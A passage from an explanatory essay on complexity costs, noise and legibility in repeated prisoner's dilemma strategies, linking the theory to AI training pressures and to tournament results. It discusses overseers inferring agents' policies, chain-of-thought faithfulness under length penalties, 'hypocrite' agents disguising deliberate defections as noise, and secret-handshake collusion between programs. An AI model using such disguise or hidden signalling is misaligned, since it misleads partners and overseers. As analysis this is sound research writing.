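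Volij also studied a population that learns. In each period, every player looks at a sample of the machines others chose in the previous period and adopts a best reply to them, picking at random if several are equally good. If machines can't exceed a fixed size, everyone eventually chooses always-defect, whatever they started with, because all the players may at some point adopt the same machine, one to which always-defect is the only best reply. Once everyone defects, nobody has a reason to change. But the proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and in a large population it could be extremely rare for all the players to adopt such a machine at once.

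Van Veelen and García ran simulations with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and compared fees of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero. In endless games, a fee of 0.1 brought cooperation close to zero. As the fee fell, average cooperation rose towards the level it had without a fee. It did not jump between a tiny fee and none, although the theory of stable strategies suggests it should. With a fee of 0.001, an unused punishing state is such a small handicap that Tit for Tat disappears almost as slowly as it would by chance. Larger machines that always defect are also nearly as fit as the one-state version, so they can still drift in and open the way to cooperation.

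A fixed penalty for complexity reduces cooperation more in a larger population, where small differences in payoff are less likely to be overridden by chance. Van Veelen and García conclude that average cooperation can range from zero to the level it reaches without a penalty, depending on the size of the penalty and of the population. The penalty reduces cooperation because it lowers the payoffs of the more complex strategies that usually lead a population out of defection.

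### What an observer can work out

Van Veelen and García point out that in an endless game, a co-player can figure out any strategy that has no unused states. Two copies of such a strategy visit every state when they play each other, so after any test, the tester can return the strategy to its normal cycle by making the moves a copy would make from there. The test therefore doesn't lower the tester's long-run average payoff. Testing grim trigger, by contrast, provokes permanent punishment. A penalty on complexity makes policies easier for co-players to learn by removing such punishments, although the punishments can survive when the penalty is close to zero.

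An overseer who watches without testing learns less. When two copies play each other, each state always meets the same move, so the record shows only one of the two transitions from each state. For Tat for Tit, the record fits four machines of the same size, two of which are toothless. For a three-state password machine it fits 27, and for an 11-state one it fits more than 285 billion. The machines in each group carry the same fee, so knowing that the fee has removed every unused state doesn't help the overseer tell them apart.

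Always-defect is the exception, because an overseer can infer its whole rule from the record. If a penalty on complexity has eliminated unused states, a machine that always defects against its own copy can have only one state, and a one-state machine does the same thing whatever its opponent does. The policy that the penalty makes easiest to read therefore never cooperates. Schlag shows that, among the equilibrium strategies that copies play against each other, only always-defect has no counterpart that behaves the same way in play but doesn't punish deviations.

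Cooperators that survive the fee are easy to misjudge. Someone who sees only the opening rounds would take a password machine for a defector, and someone who sees only the later rounds would take it for an unconditional cooperator. It also treats outsiders very differently from its own copies, as the long-run averages for a machine with two opening defections show:

| Opponent | Password machine's average | Opponent's average |
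|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Password machine with three opening defections | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Tit for Tat | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Always cooperate | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Always defect | 0.67 | 2.33 |

Two password machines whose openings differ by a single round never establish cooperation. Tit for Tat also fails to establish it with a password machine, because it keeps mistiming its moves. A learner could work out the password easily. If it defects in every round, it sees the machine cooperate once every three rounds, which reveals how many defections the password requires. After that, it only has to cooperate when the machine does. A fixed machine without enough states can't carry out this strategy, even if the password is known.

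A fee can also help keep part of each machine hidden if players choose their machines at random. Hernández and Solan let each player draw from a set of machines of the same size. After a long opening, the players reuse some of its states for their regular pattern, and the random draw hides which ones. A player who knew which states were reused could safely deviate when the opponent's machine was in one of them, because a reused state accepts either move. A player could identify these states by experimenting with a large enough machine, but the fee for the extra states would exceed the gain. As the fee approaches zero, this construction makes every feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 an equilibrium again, including the (4.3, 1.01) that Rubinstein and Abreu's result excludes.

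## Whether AI systems pay for complexity

The theorems about costly automata apply to AI agents only if something in their training or use penalises complicated policies. Current systems have three possible sources of such a penalty. Regularisation and the way neural networks learn favour policies with short descriptions, penalties on long reasoning discourage computation, and a limited context restricts how much of the past an agent can use. However, none of these penalises every state of a policy, including the states it never enters.

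### Description length

Weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that Krogh and Hertz formalised in 1991, shrinks a network's weights slightly after every training step. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, in looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, small weights correspond to a short description. The smallest total weight such a network needs to compute a complex function grows in proportion to K / log K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The proof describes the best network that training could find, and doesn't show that training finds it.

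Networks also tend to fit simple functions in preference to complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Researchers have documented it since at least 2017, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) give it a formula in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression. A rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus extra bits for every training example it predicts badly. A more complex rule therefore wins once

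number of examples > extra bits of description ÷ bits saved per example.

For instance, a rule that takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example becomes worthwhile after 100,000 examples. To test the formula, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple clue, and watermarks were a more accurate one that required memorising many patterns. The predicted and actual amounts of data at which the networks switched clues had a correlation of 0.976.

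These networks classified images and didn't play games, but the same arithmetic might apply to policies. A response that an agent needs in one game out of a thousand would eventually save enough to justify its added description length. A punishment that the agent never uses saves nothing, so no amount of training would justify including it. Description length would then resemble Rubinstein's penalty for complexity, except that the penalty per game would shrink as training went on.

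In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one task, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It can memorise the urns in its training data and work out which one the balls came from, or apply a general rule that counts the colours drawn so far. The general rule has a shorter description, but memorising is more accurate on familiar urns. Networks trained on a greater variety of urns tended to use the general rule, while longer training shifted them towards memorising. A formula that weighs accuracy against description length, using three fitted constants, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

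The evidence conflicts on whether larger networks have a stronger or weaker bias toward simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorising in wider networks, which suggests a weaker bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that larger networks often have a stronger one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the bias also depends on the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. Developers therefore influence the bias through their design choices, perhaps without meaning to.

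A simple rule may also respond badly to situations not covered in training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that recent accounts define simplicity for individual networks but don't prove that simpler networks generalise better.

### Computation and memory

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Long reasoning takes time and money, so developers reward shorter reasoning. The method in *HMPO*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), resembles Rubinstein's ordering, in which payoff comes first and the number of states second. The model writes ten answers to each maths problem, and the median length of the correct ones becomes the budget. Wrong answers earn no reward, however short they are. Across three models, this method cut the number of tokens (words or parts of words) by 19% to 46%, and average accuracy fell by less than one percentage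 point.

This reward works roughly like a limit on length. At the setting Zheng and colleagues used, a correct answer earns the full reward if its length is below about 87% of the budget, and nothing if it reaches the budget. The limit tightens as the model's answers get shorter. In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a coding agent, a successful run can use a certain number of tokens without penalty, after which the deduction grows with the logarithm of the run's length. Some penalties also vary with difficulty. One in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) penalizes tokens more heavily on problems the model usually solves, which should encourage quick habits in familiar situations and longer thought elsewhere.

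*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutor model with a length penalty. Its student is a second language model whose weights stay fixed. In each turn, the tutor may use 150 tokens of visible text and 512 of private reasoning without penalty. A message of 300 visible tokens halves the multiplier for that turn, and one of 450 cuts it to a fifth. This shows that at least some developers penalize computation in multi-agent training. Because only the tutor learns, the experiment can't show what happens when both sides do.

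Mildly penalizing an agent's computation can remove wasted reasoning without making the agent less capable, but a harsher penalty can reduce accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a small model trained without a length penalty averaged 45.7% accuracy and 6,613 tokens. An adaptive penalty reduced the average to 4,367 tokens while accuracy rose to 46.5%. A cruder penalty reduced it to 2,930 tokens, but accuracy fell to 42.7%. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* likewise finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length.

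Shorter reasoning may be more legible to overseers. Luc Feron and a co-author tested this in *side effects of length penalty in rl* by giving models multiple-choice questions that hinted at one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Models trained with a length penalty acknowledged this more often, even among responses of equal length. An earlier study found the opposite, but it only searched the text for words from the hint. The newer measure is better because a model can mention a hint while claiming to ignore it. However, the newer result comes from a single kind of test on fairly small models.

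A model's memory is also limited by its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a window of a million tokens, which would hold 10,000 rounds of a repeated game at 100 tokens a round. Neyman's result about players too small to count to the last round would then rarely apply. The limit matters more for agents whose work produces a lot of text. *FrogNano* halves the reward for a correct run that reaches the context limit, and its agent can summarise its history to save space. In a game, an agent whose summary left out who had defected could not respond to the defection.

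Length penalties and context limits apply only to computation and memory that an agent actually uses. An agent that would punish a defection uses no extra computation or memory while everyone cooperates, unless it has to reason in every round about whether to punish.

### What happens to unused responses

An automaton gets smaller when it loses a state, but most neural networks have a fixed number of weights, so a network that always cooperates is as large as one that would also punish a defector. If no co-player defects during training, both networks earn the same reward. Weight decay still slightly penalises the ability to punish, because every non-zero weight adds to the total that Musat analyses. But a network usually uses the same weights for many responses, so it may have no separate part for punishment that could be removed.

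Although keeping an unused response takes almost no resources, training may stop maintaining it. Each training step adjusts the weights to improve behaviour in the situations that occur, and can damage behaviour in other situations without lowering the reward. Weight decay would usually damage the response more slowly. If it shrinks the weights by 0.001% per step, a weight that nothing else maintains takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

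The urn experiments provide some evidence of this kind of forgetting. At intermediate numbers of urns, the networks learned to predict draws from unfamiliar urns well, then lost that ability with further training. The training data contained only familiar urns, so the networks weren't penalized for losing it. However, another strategy was more accurate than the general rule on those urns. An unused punishment might have no better alternative to replace it, so it might last longer.

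Feron and a co-author showed that a network can stop using a procedure without losing it. They asked a model to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained only one. Before training with a length penalty, the model checked every word and answered correctly 94% of the time. Afterwards its accuracy was 84%, and in half of the failures it had checked whole paragraphs at a time. When they prompted it to work step by step, it went back to checking every word. Their training method may have helped preserve the old procedure, because it adjusted a small set of added weights and penalised departures from the original model.

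The claim that trained agents drop unused punishments, as Rubinstein's machines do, is therefore inferred rather than found by experiment. Trained agents may be more like a drifting population with no penalty for complexity, since the unused response can change in any direction without affecting the reward. An overseer who saw only cooperation could not tell whether the punishment had survived. If it had faded, policy gradient might take a long time to restore it, because the method is slow to revive rarely chosen actions.

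### One rule for many games

An agent that plays many games can also save on complexity by using the same rule in all of them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) model this in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. In their main example, players *i* and *j* each choose a number, which one can think of as an amount of effort. Player *i* earns

aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ),

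where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two choices and m is a positive constant. If κ is positive, each player's effort helps the other, and if κ is negative, it hurts the other. Some players maximise their own payoff plus α times the other's. A positive α is altruism, a negative α is spite, and an α of zero is concern only for oneself.

The economist Alex Possajennikov had shown in 2000 that if everyone maximises in this way and knows everyone else's α, the only evolutionarily stable value is κ/(2 − κ). With m = 1, each player then earns:

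| | Both have α = 0 | Both have the stable α | Both have α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **κ = 0.5 (effort helps)** | 0.444 | 0.469 (α = 1/3) | 0.500 |
| **κ = −0.5 (effort hurts)** | 0.160 | 0.156 (α = −0.2) | 0.167 |

Concern for the other player can raise a player's own payoff because it changes how the other responds. If κ is 0.5 and both players are selfish, each chooses 0.667. If one of them instead has an α of 1/3, that player chooses 0.727, the selfish player's best response rises to 0.682, and the altruist's payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.446. The preference works as a commitment, like Frank's blush, but only if the other player knows about it.

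DiGiovanni and colleagues then add players who choose a fixed number regardless of their opponent. In a population of altruists with an α of 1/3, everyone chooses 0.75. A player fixed at 0.75 earns the same and can spread by drift, so altruism is no longer evolutionarily stable. If maximising carries any penalty, the fixed player does strictly better. But a population fixed at 0.75 isn't stable either, because the best reply to 0.75 is 0.6875. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.667 regardless of the opponent, which is what two selfish players would choose. Within one game, a penalty on complexity therefore removes both the maximising and the concern for others.

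When players face several games, fixed choices become a disadvantage because each different number a player uses carries a penalty. A maximiser incurs that penalty once, for its single α, plus a small penalty for maximising. With penalties of 0.001 per number and 0.00001 for maximising, a player who uses two fixed numbers loses 0.002 and a maximiser loses 0.00101. If the penalty per number is large enough, the players with fixed choices disappear. The remaining players all respond to one another's preferences, so concern for or against others can be advantageous again.

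DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this with simulated populations of ten players and two games. In each of 30 rounds, every player adopted the best reply to a randomly chosen opponent, apart from occasional random changes. In one experiment, players divided their time equally between a game in which they had almost no effect on others and a game whose κ varied between runs. Players became altruistic when κ was strongly positive and spiteful when it was strongly negative. When κ was between −0.1 and 0.1, α stayed near zero. At κ = −0.01, the two games were so alike that players used one fixed number instead of maximising.

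An uncommon game could also shape how players treated each other in a more common one. When one game had a κ of −0.75 and the other a κ of 0.05, even a small proportion of the harmful game made the players spiteful, and raising that proportion above about 10% made little difference. When κ was 0.5 in one game and −0.5 in the other, a penalty of 0.0015 per parameter led every population to a maximising rule with some concern for or against others. The players' combined payoff was highest when the harmful game took up half of their time or less, but close to its lowest when it took up 90%, which shows that a compact general rule can be hostile.

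These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not that real penalties for complexity are large enough. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for learned habits to roughly the lowest level at which maximisers nearly always won, which was 100 to 200 times the penalty for maximising. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops the ability to reason once, whereas it has to learn a new habit for every situation and recognise when to use it.

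That defence fits some pressures in AI training better than others. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the initial training on broad data, makes complex solutions easier to learn later. A language model may therefore start multi-agent training having already learned most of what general reasoning requires. A length penalty discourages such reasoning, because it reduces the model's reward every time the model reasons. Pressure towards short descriptions therefore favours one general rule, but ready-made habits do better when the pressure is towards short computations.

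The model also applies to secret handshakes, which could otherwise let mutants move a population away from a poor outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such mutants must choose differently for different opponents, and assume that this carries a larger complexity penalty than ordinary maximising. A rare mutant then earns the same as fixed players before penalties are subtracted and less afterwards, so it can't spread. They prove this for one game and conjecture it for several.

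The protection is limited unless mutants are extremely rare. In the game with κ = 0.5, two handshakers can earn 0.500 from each other, compared with the residents' 0.444. If the handshake carries a penalty of 0.001, the mutants do better than the residents once they exceed about 1.8% of a large population. Penalties also don't block every kind of handshake, since password machines can survive a modest one.

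### Whether one goal is easier to understand

If these results carry over to AI, broad training may replace many small rules with one general reasoner. In the urn experiments, more varied tasks likewise favoured the general rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement-learning agents trained together may come to want others to do well or badly, to the extent that their tasks fit the model's assumptions. The model assumes, for example, that players know each other's preferences, although agents often have reason to hide them.

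A general reasoner may have a short description and still be hard to forecast case by case. An observer can look up a fixed player's choice in a list, but to forecast a maximiser's choice, the observer has to know the game and the opponent and work out the best response. For example, with κ at 0.5, a player whose α is 1/3 chooses 0.75 against its own kind, 0.73 against a selfish maximiser and 0.57 against a player fixed at 0.2.

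But one goal can be easier to understand than many habits. Anyone who knows α and the rules of a new game can calculate what a maximiser will do, whereas a list of choices for 100 games doesn't help with the next one. An observer can work out α from a single game. For example, if κ is 0.5 and two identical maximisers choose 0.75, α is 1/3.

To infer a player's goal from its choices, the observer has to choose the right test. When κ is close to zero, every maximiser chooses about m/2, so altruistic and spiteful players look alike. Even in a game that reveals α, a choice of 0.75 could come from a player that always chooses 0.75, so the observer would have to change the opponent's choice and see whether the player responds. An AI agent's goal may also be much more complicated than one number, and an observer who assumes the wrong kind of goal could explain all the past choices and still predict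 the next one badly.

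## What noise does to simple and complex strategies

When complexity lowers a strategy's score, players drop punishments they never use. Noise, a small chance that each intended move comes out wrong, has the opposite effect because it forces players to use those punishments. Two friendly players will then sometimes see each other defect, and strategies that tied in an error-free game start to earn different payoffs. Tit for Tat does badly under noise, but small changes to it recover most of the lost payoff.

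### How one mistake echoes

Suppose players A and B both use Tit for Tat, and A defects by mistake in round 10. In round 11, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 12 and keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both players defecting.

The long-run average follows from tracing each move back to its source. A's move in round 12 copies B's move in round 11, which copied A's move in round 10. The game therefore contains two separate chains of copies, one running through A's even-numbered and B's odd-numbered moves and the other through the rest. Both chains start with cooperation, and every error switches one of them from cooperation to defection or back. After many errors, each chain is equally likely to carry either move. The chains don't affect each other, so the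 four possible outcomes of a round become equally common, and each player averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points.

Two players tossing coins would do just as well.

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that this sharp decline happens however rare the errors are. The error rate ε only determines how long it takes. After t rounds, a chain still carries cooperation with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2, so Tit for Tat loses little in short games with few errors. Over 200 rounds, two Tit for Tat players average about 2.46 points a round if 1% of moves go wrong, but 2.90 if 0.1% do.

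With 1% errors, an unconditional cooperator in a population of Tit for Tat players does much better than Tit for Tat in long games. It averages 2.96 points because it never answers a mistake with a defection. Unconditional cooperators therefore no longer have to spread by chance, which speeds up the first step of the indirect invasion described earlier.

Errors also help an observer distinguish strategies that look the same while everyone cooperates, such as Tit for Tat and grim trigger. At an error rate of 1%, two players together make about two mistakes every 100 rounds, and their responses show which strategy they are using. Errors during training might also keep an AI agent from unlearning its punishments, since it would have to use them now and then. The tournaments below don't test this inference directly.

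### Small repairs

The simplest repair is generosity. Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability q. Molander found that a player can add some generosity of this kind without inviting exploitation. The limit on q comes from the condition given earlier for steady cooperation to be the best reply, 3δ(a − b) ≥ 1 + a. Here a, the chance of cooperation after a cooperative move, is 1, and b, the chance after a defection, is q. The condition becomes

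3δ(1 − q) ≥ 2,

and in a very long game, where δ is close to 1, it allows q to be at most 1/3. If the player forgives one defection in three, an echo lasts for three defections on average, including the original mistake.

The forgiveness has to be random. If a player forgave exactly every third defection, an opponent could keep count and deliberately defect when the next defection would be forgiven. Random forgiveness makes the policy slightly less predictable, though its description is still short.

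Contrite Tit for Tat keeps track of who was at fault. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates once, and A accepts the punishment and keeps cooperating. Both cooperate again two rounds after the mistake. This works only if A knows that its own move went wrong. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) points out that contrition is less useful in tournaments where programs don't get this information.

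Win-Stay, Lose-Shift recovers just as quickly in a different way. When A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch to cooperation. Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round with a player who always defects.

The table compares these rules in very long games. It assumes that players can see their own mistakes.

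| Strategy | States | Average against its own copy, with 1% errors | Always-defect's average against it, without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Tit for Tat | 2 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2 | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| Generous Tit for Tat (q = 1/3) | 2, with a random choice | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | 3 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 2.99 | 5.00 |

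In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the three repairs using tournaments, simulated populations and theory. Generous Tit for Tat did very well among players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite Tit for Tat did even better among players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift was not robust, as one would expect from the last column of the table.

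No pair of players can average more than 2.99 points at this error rate, since even two players who always mean to cooperate sometimes fail. Rules with two or three states therefore recover nearly all the points that Tit for Tat loses to noise. If everyone in a population used the same one of these rules, a more complicated rule could add at most 0.04 points a round. Complexity can help more in a population with a mix of rules, where a defection may be an accident, a justified punishment or an attempt at exploitation, and the best response depends on which it is.

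### Axelrod's second tournament with errors

The programs people sent to Axelrod are a mixed field of this kind. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices and Axelrod had run it only once. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's entry, known by its file name k42r, won about 31%, so a more complicated program might have won Axelrod's single run.

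Borufsen's program usually plays much like Tit for Tat, but it has extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and starts defecting if the opponent seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting. Without errors, these additions made almost no difference. The program averaged 2.861 points a round, and Tit for Tat averaged 2.878.

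Knight and colleagues then reversed 1% of the moves at random. Tit for Tat fell to 28th place out of 63, while Borufsen's program stayed in the top ten. The new winner had finished 47th in the original tournament. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and programs that cooperated slightly less than average tended to do better. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the sophisticated entries were more complex than Axelrod's error-free tournament required, and did better once moves could go wrong. They add that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors.

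Tit for Tat can still win when there is noise. Au and Nau mention two earlier reruns of Axelrod's tournaments in which players sometimes misperceived a move, rather than making the wrong one. Tit for Tat won the rerun of the first tournament, which had a 1% misperception rate. It came sixth in a version of the second with 21 programs and a 10% rate.

Tit for Tat's record without errors also depended heavily on which strategies it faced. Knight and colleagues took 209 newer strategies from the Axelrod library and added one to four of them to the original entries in every possible combination, for a total of almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won between 61% and 85% of them, depending on how many strategies were added. In a blog post of the same title (2025), Knight reads this as a sign that the original field was unusually well suited to Tit for Tat, and calls it a mistake to generalise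 from that field. The interpretation is convincing, because Tit for Tat finished only 57th out of 272 when all the newer strategies entered together.

### Strategies trained to win

Most of the leaders in that larger field were trained strategies. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had produced them years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by optimising strategies against more than 170 opponents. For most strategies they used an evolutionary algorithm with 40 candidates, which ran for 500 generations. In each generation it kept the ten best candidates and filled the other places with altered versions. For the rest they used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves through the possible settings towards those that have scored well. Neither method is the gradient training that developers use for large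 neural networks.

The candidates took several forms, including finite automata, small neural networks and lookup tables. The most successful table based each move on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, which makes 64 possible situations. Harper and colleagues entered the trained strategies in a tournament with 176 entrants and 200 rounds per game, and repeated it 50,000 times. Without noise, trained strategies took the top 11 places, and Tit for Tat never won. The best trained strategies never defected first, cooperated with one another and took advantage of weaker programs.

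Harper and colleagues conclude that complex strategies can be very effective, contrary to the folklore around Axelrod's tournaments. But when moves never went wrong, complexity added little to the score. One trained strategy used only four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. It cooperated every time after mutual cooperation, about half the time after being exploited, never after exploiting the opponent, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. It averaged 2.901 points, compared with 2.955 for the winning strategy, a lookup table.

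Three of the trained automata make it possible to separate the effect of size from the effect of training with noise:

| Automaton | Training | Average without noise | Average with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states | Without noise | 2.910 | 2.393 |
| 16 states | Without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16 states | With noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |

Without noise, the 16-state machine scored 0.042 points more than the four-state machine, but the four-state machine did slightly better in noise that neither had been trained for. Training with noise helped the larger machine far more than its extra states had. If as little as 0.004 points had been deducted for each state, the four-state machine would have beaten both larger machines in the noise-free tournament. The comparison lacks a four-state machine trained with noise, which would show whether coping with errors takes more states. Harper and colleagues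 say they did not search for the smallest strategies that would be good enough, and training left two states of one 16-state machine disconnected from the rest.

In a larger study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew 11,400 random sets of 3 to 195 strategies from a pool of 195. They ran four tournaments with each set: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise, one with an uncertain end, and one with both. That gave about 45,600 tournaments. For noise, they concentrated on the 1,150 tournaments in which no more than 10% of moves went wrong.

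Trained strategies took most of the top places when there was no noise and the number of rounds was fixed, but no strategy won under all conditions. The 16-state machine trained with noise did well most consistently, finishing second or fourth in each of the four tournament types. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore replace Axelrod's warning against being too clever with "It's ok to be clever".

The figures from Glynatsi and colleagues support that wording but no stronger claim. They measured memory as the share of a game's rounds that a strategy takes into account, and its correlation with rank was −0.10 without noise and −0.08 with it. Lower ranks are better, so strategies with longer memories did slightly better. In a regression that also included how the strategies behaved, going from no memory to memory of the whole game was associated with a gain of about one place in a field of 100.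 Behaviour mattered much more. With noise, for example, the tendency to cooperate after mutual defection had a correlation of 0.55 with rank, so strategies that often did this tended to finish low. Winners of noisy tournaments typically forgave about half of the defections they suffered, though forgiving more than that was associated with worse results.

However, memory is a poor measure of complexity. As Gaffney and colleagues' example showed, a machine with two states can have unlimited memory depth, and this measure would give it the same value as a neural network that uses the whole history. The low correlation is good evidence that remembering more rounds doesn't help much by itself, but it is little evidence about whether a longer rule helps.

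Another, simpler explanation for the trained strategies' high ranks is that they had practised against most of the programs they later faced, which is why Glynatsi and colleagues expected them to do well. The 272-strategy tournament partly tests this explanation because it added Axelrod's original entries, many of which the trained strategies had probably not faced in training. The trained strategies still took 11 of the top 16 places, and the same lookup table came first. But more than three-quarters of the field came from the library that Harper and colleagues had drawn on for training. With 5% noise, an entry that had finished 36th in Axelrod's tournament came third overall, ahead of most of the trained strategies.

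The library is also a biased sample of possible strategies, because it contains those that researchers and volunteers thought worth writing, including many variations on Tit for Tat. Nearly all of these programs follow rules that don't change from one game to the next, so a clear policy meets few opponents that could learn to reward it.

Rank in a tournament also differs from survival in a population, where weak strategies disappear. The trained strategies gained part of their lead by exploiting weak programs. As those programs disappeared, the trained strategies would lose those points, as HARRINGTON did in Axelrod's simulation. The remaining strong strategies would mostly cooperate with one another. The advantage of an elaborate rule would then shrink towards the few hundredths of a point that generous and contrite Tit for Tat fail to earn, unless new exploiters kept arriving.

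### Telling accidents from intentions

The Derived Belief Strategy, which led the noisy tournaments, was written by hand. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed it to work out whether an unexpected defection was deliberate (*Accident or Intention*, 2006). It came first in at least three-quarters of Harper and colleagues' repeats with 5% noise, averaging 2.573 points compared with 2.534 for the best trained strategy. In Glynatsi and colleagues' study, it won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered. It didn't win at 1% noise in Harper and colleagues' tests, and it was not among the top 15 when games had both noise and an uncertain end. Many of those games were short, which probably left it too little time to learn.

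The program models its opponent with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and starts with the rules for Tit for Tat. When the opponent has responded to an outcome in the same way several times in a row (three times in Au and Nau's illustration), the program treats that response as a fixed rule. If the opponent then breaks the rule, the program keeps acting as if the rule held and starts counting violations. A single move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. The most successful version treated the opponent as having changed only when the count went above four. The program chooses the moves that would earn the most over the next 60 rounds if the opponent kept to the four rules.

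Suppose the program has been cooperating with a Tit for Tat player, who defects by mistake. The program has seen this player respond to mutual cooperation with cooperation many times, so it treats the defection as noise and cooperates again. Tit for Tat copies that move, so the defection lasts only one round. Two Tit for Tat players would have kept retaliating until the next error.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 competition with 165 programs, games of 200 rounds and 10% noise. The best version came third with an average of 408 points a game, while Tit for Tat came 33rd with 388. Against programs that weren't part of a team, the best version achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds and Tit for Tat in 33%. Au and Nau also entered a program that learned its opponent's habits but couldn't detect noise. It placed around 30th in three of the five runs and around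 70th in the other two. Detecting noise therefore seems to have mattered more than modelling alone, although the program without noise detection also had a separate rule for forgiving.

The two programs that finished higher relied on secret handshakes. Each had 19 partner programs that recognised it by its opening moves and then let it exploit them. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how team members can recognise one another by a prearranged sequence even when some moves go wrong. Noise at this level evidently doesn't rule out private signals. But the partners lost points by letting their leader exploit them, and the winning team averaged only 380 points across all its members.

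Au and Nau write that their program works well when the opponent's choices are wholly or mostly deterministic, and they credit its success to the "clarity of behavior" that Axelrod had recommended. They did not test whether it does worse against less clear opponents, but its design makes some dependence on clarity unavoidable. The program recognises an accident only as a departure from a fixed rule. An opponent that chooses by tossing a coin has no fixed rules, so any rule the program inferred would be false.

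Opponents also have to be fairly simple, because the program's four rules cover only the previous round. Tit for Two Tats defects after two defections in a row, which the four rules can't express. Its response to a single defection therefore looks partly random to the program, although it is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows the strategy. An opponent can still be random in some situations. Generous Tit for Tat responds to defections at random, but after mutual cooperation its rule is always to cooperate, and that is enough for the program to recognise its accidental defections.

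One agent's sophistication can therefore depend on the legibility of others, and the legible agents benefit as well. A Tit for Tat player does far better with a partner that overlooks its accidents than with a copy of itself. This supports the view that an agent benefits from being understood, provided its partner is good at understanding. The sophisticated agent can also be legible. Its program is much longer than Tit for Tat, but an engineer can read its four current rules and its count of violations at any point in a game.

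A player that behaves like Tit for Tat but occasionally defects on purpose, which Au and Nau call a "hypocrite", can exploit this arrangement. If the program tolerated one deliberate defection in every ten rounds and no other moves went wrong, the hypocrite would average 3.2 points and the program 2.7. Where programs like this are common, selection could favour agents that are clear most of the time but pass off occasional deliberate defections as noise.

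An observer who keeps a longer record could still catch the hypocrite. Suppose 10% of moves go wrong and the hypocrite also intends to defect in 10% of rounds. After 200 cooperative moves by its partner, an honest Tit for Tat player would have defected about 20 times and the hypocrite about 36 times. An honest player would reach 36 defections less than once in a thousand such records. Au and Nau's program misses the pattern because it restarts its count after every move that fits the rule.

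## What small learning agents become when trained together

Researchers trained most of the tournament winners described above against opponents whose rules never changed. When several agents learn at once, each one also affects what is worth learning for the others. Experiments with small neural networks have trained such groups under different pressures, including cooperation with a fixed partner, communication, prediction by an adversary and teamwork. Some of this training makes agents easy for their partners to understand but baffling to everyone else.

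### Private conventions in Hanabi

Researchers often study cooperation with Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Two players build five stacks, one for each colour, with the cards in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The game ends after three misplayed cards.

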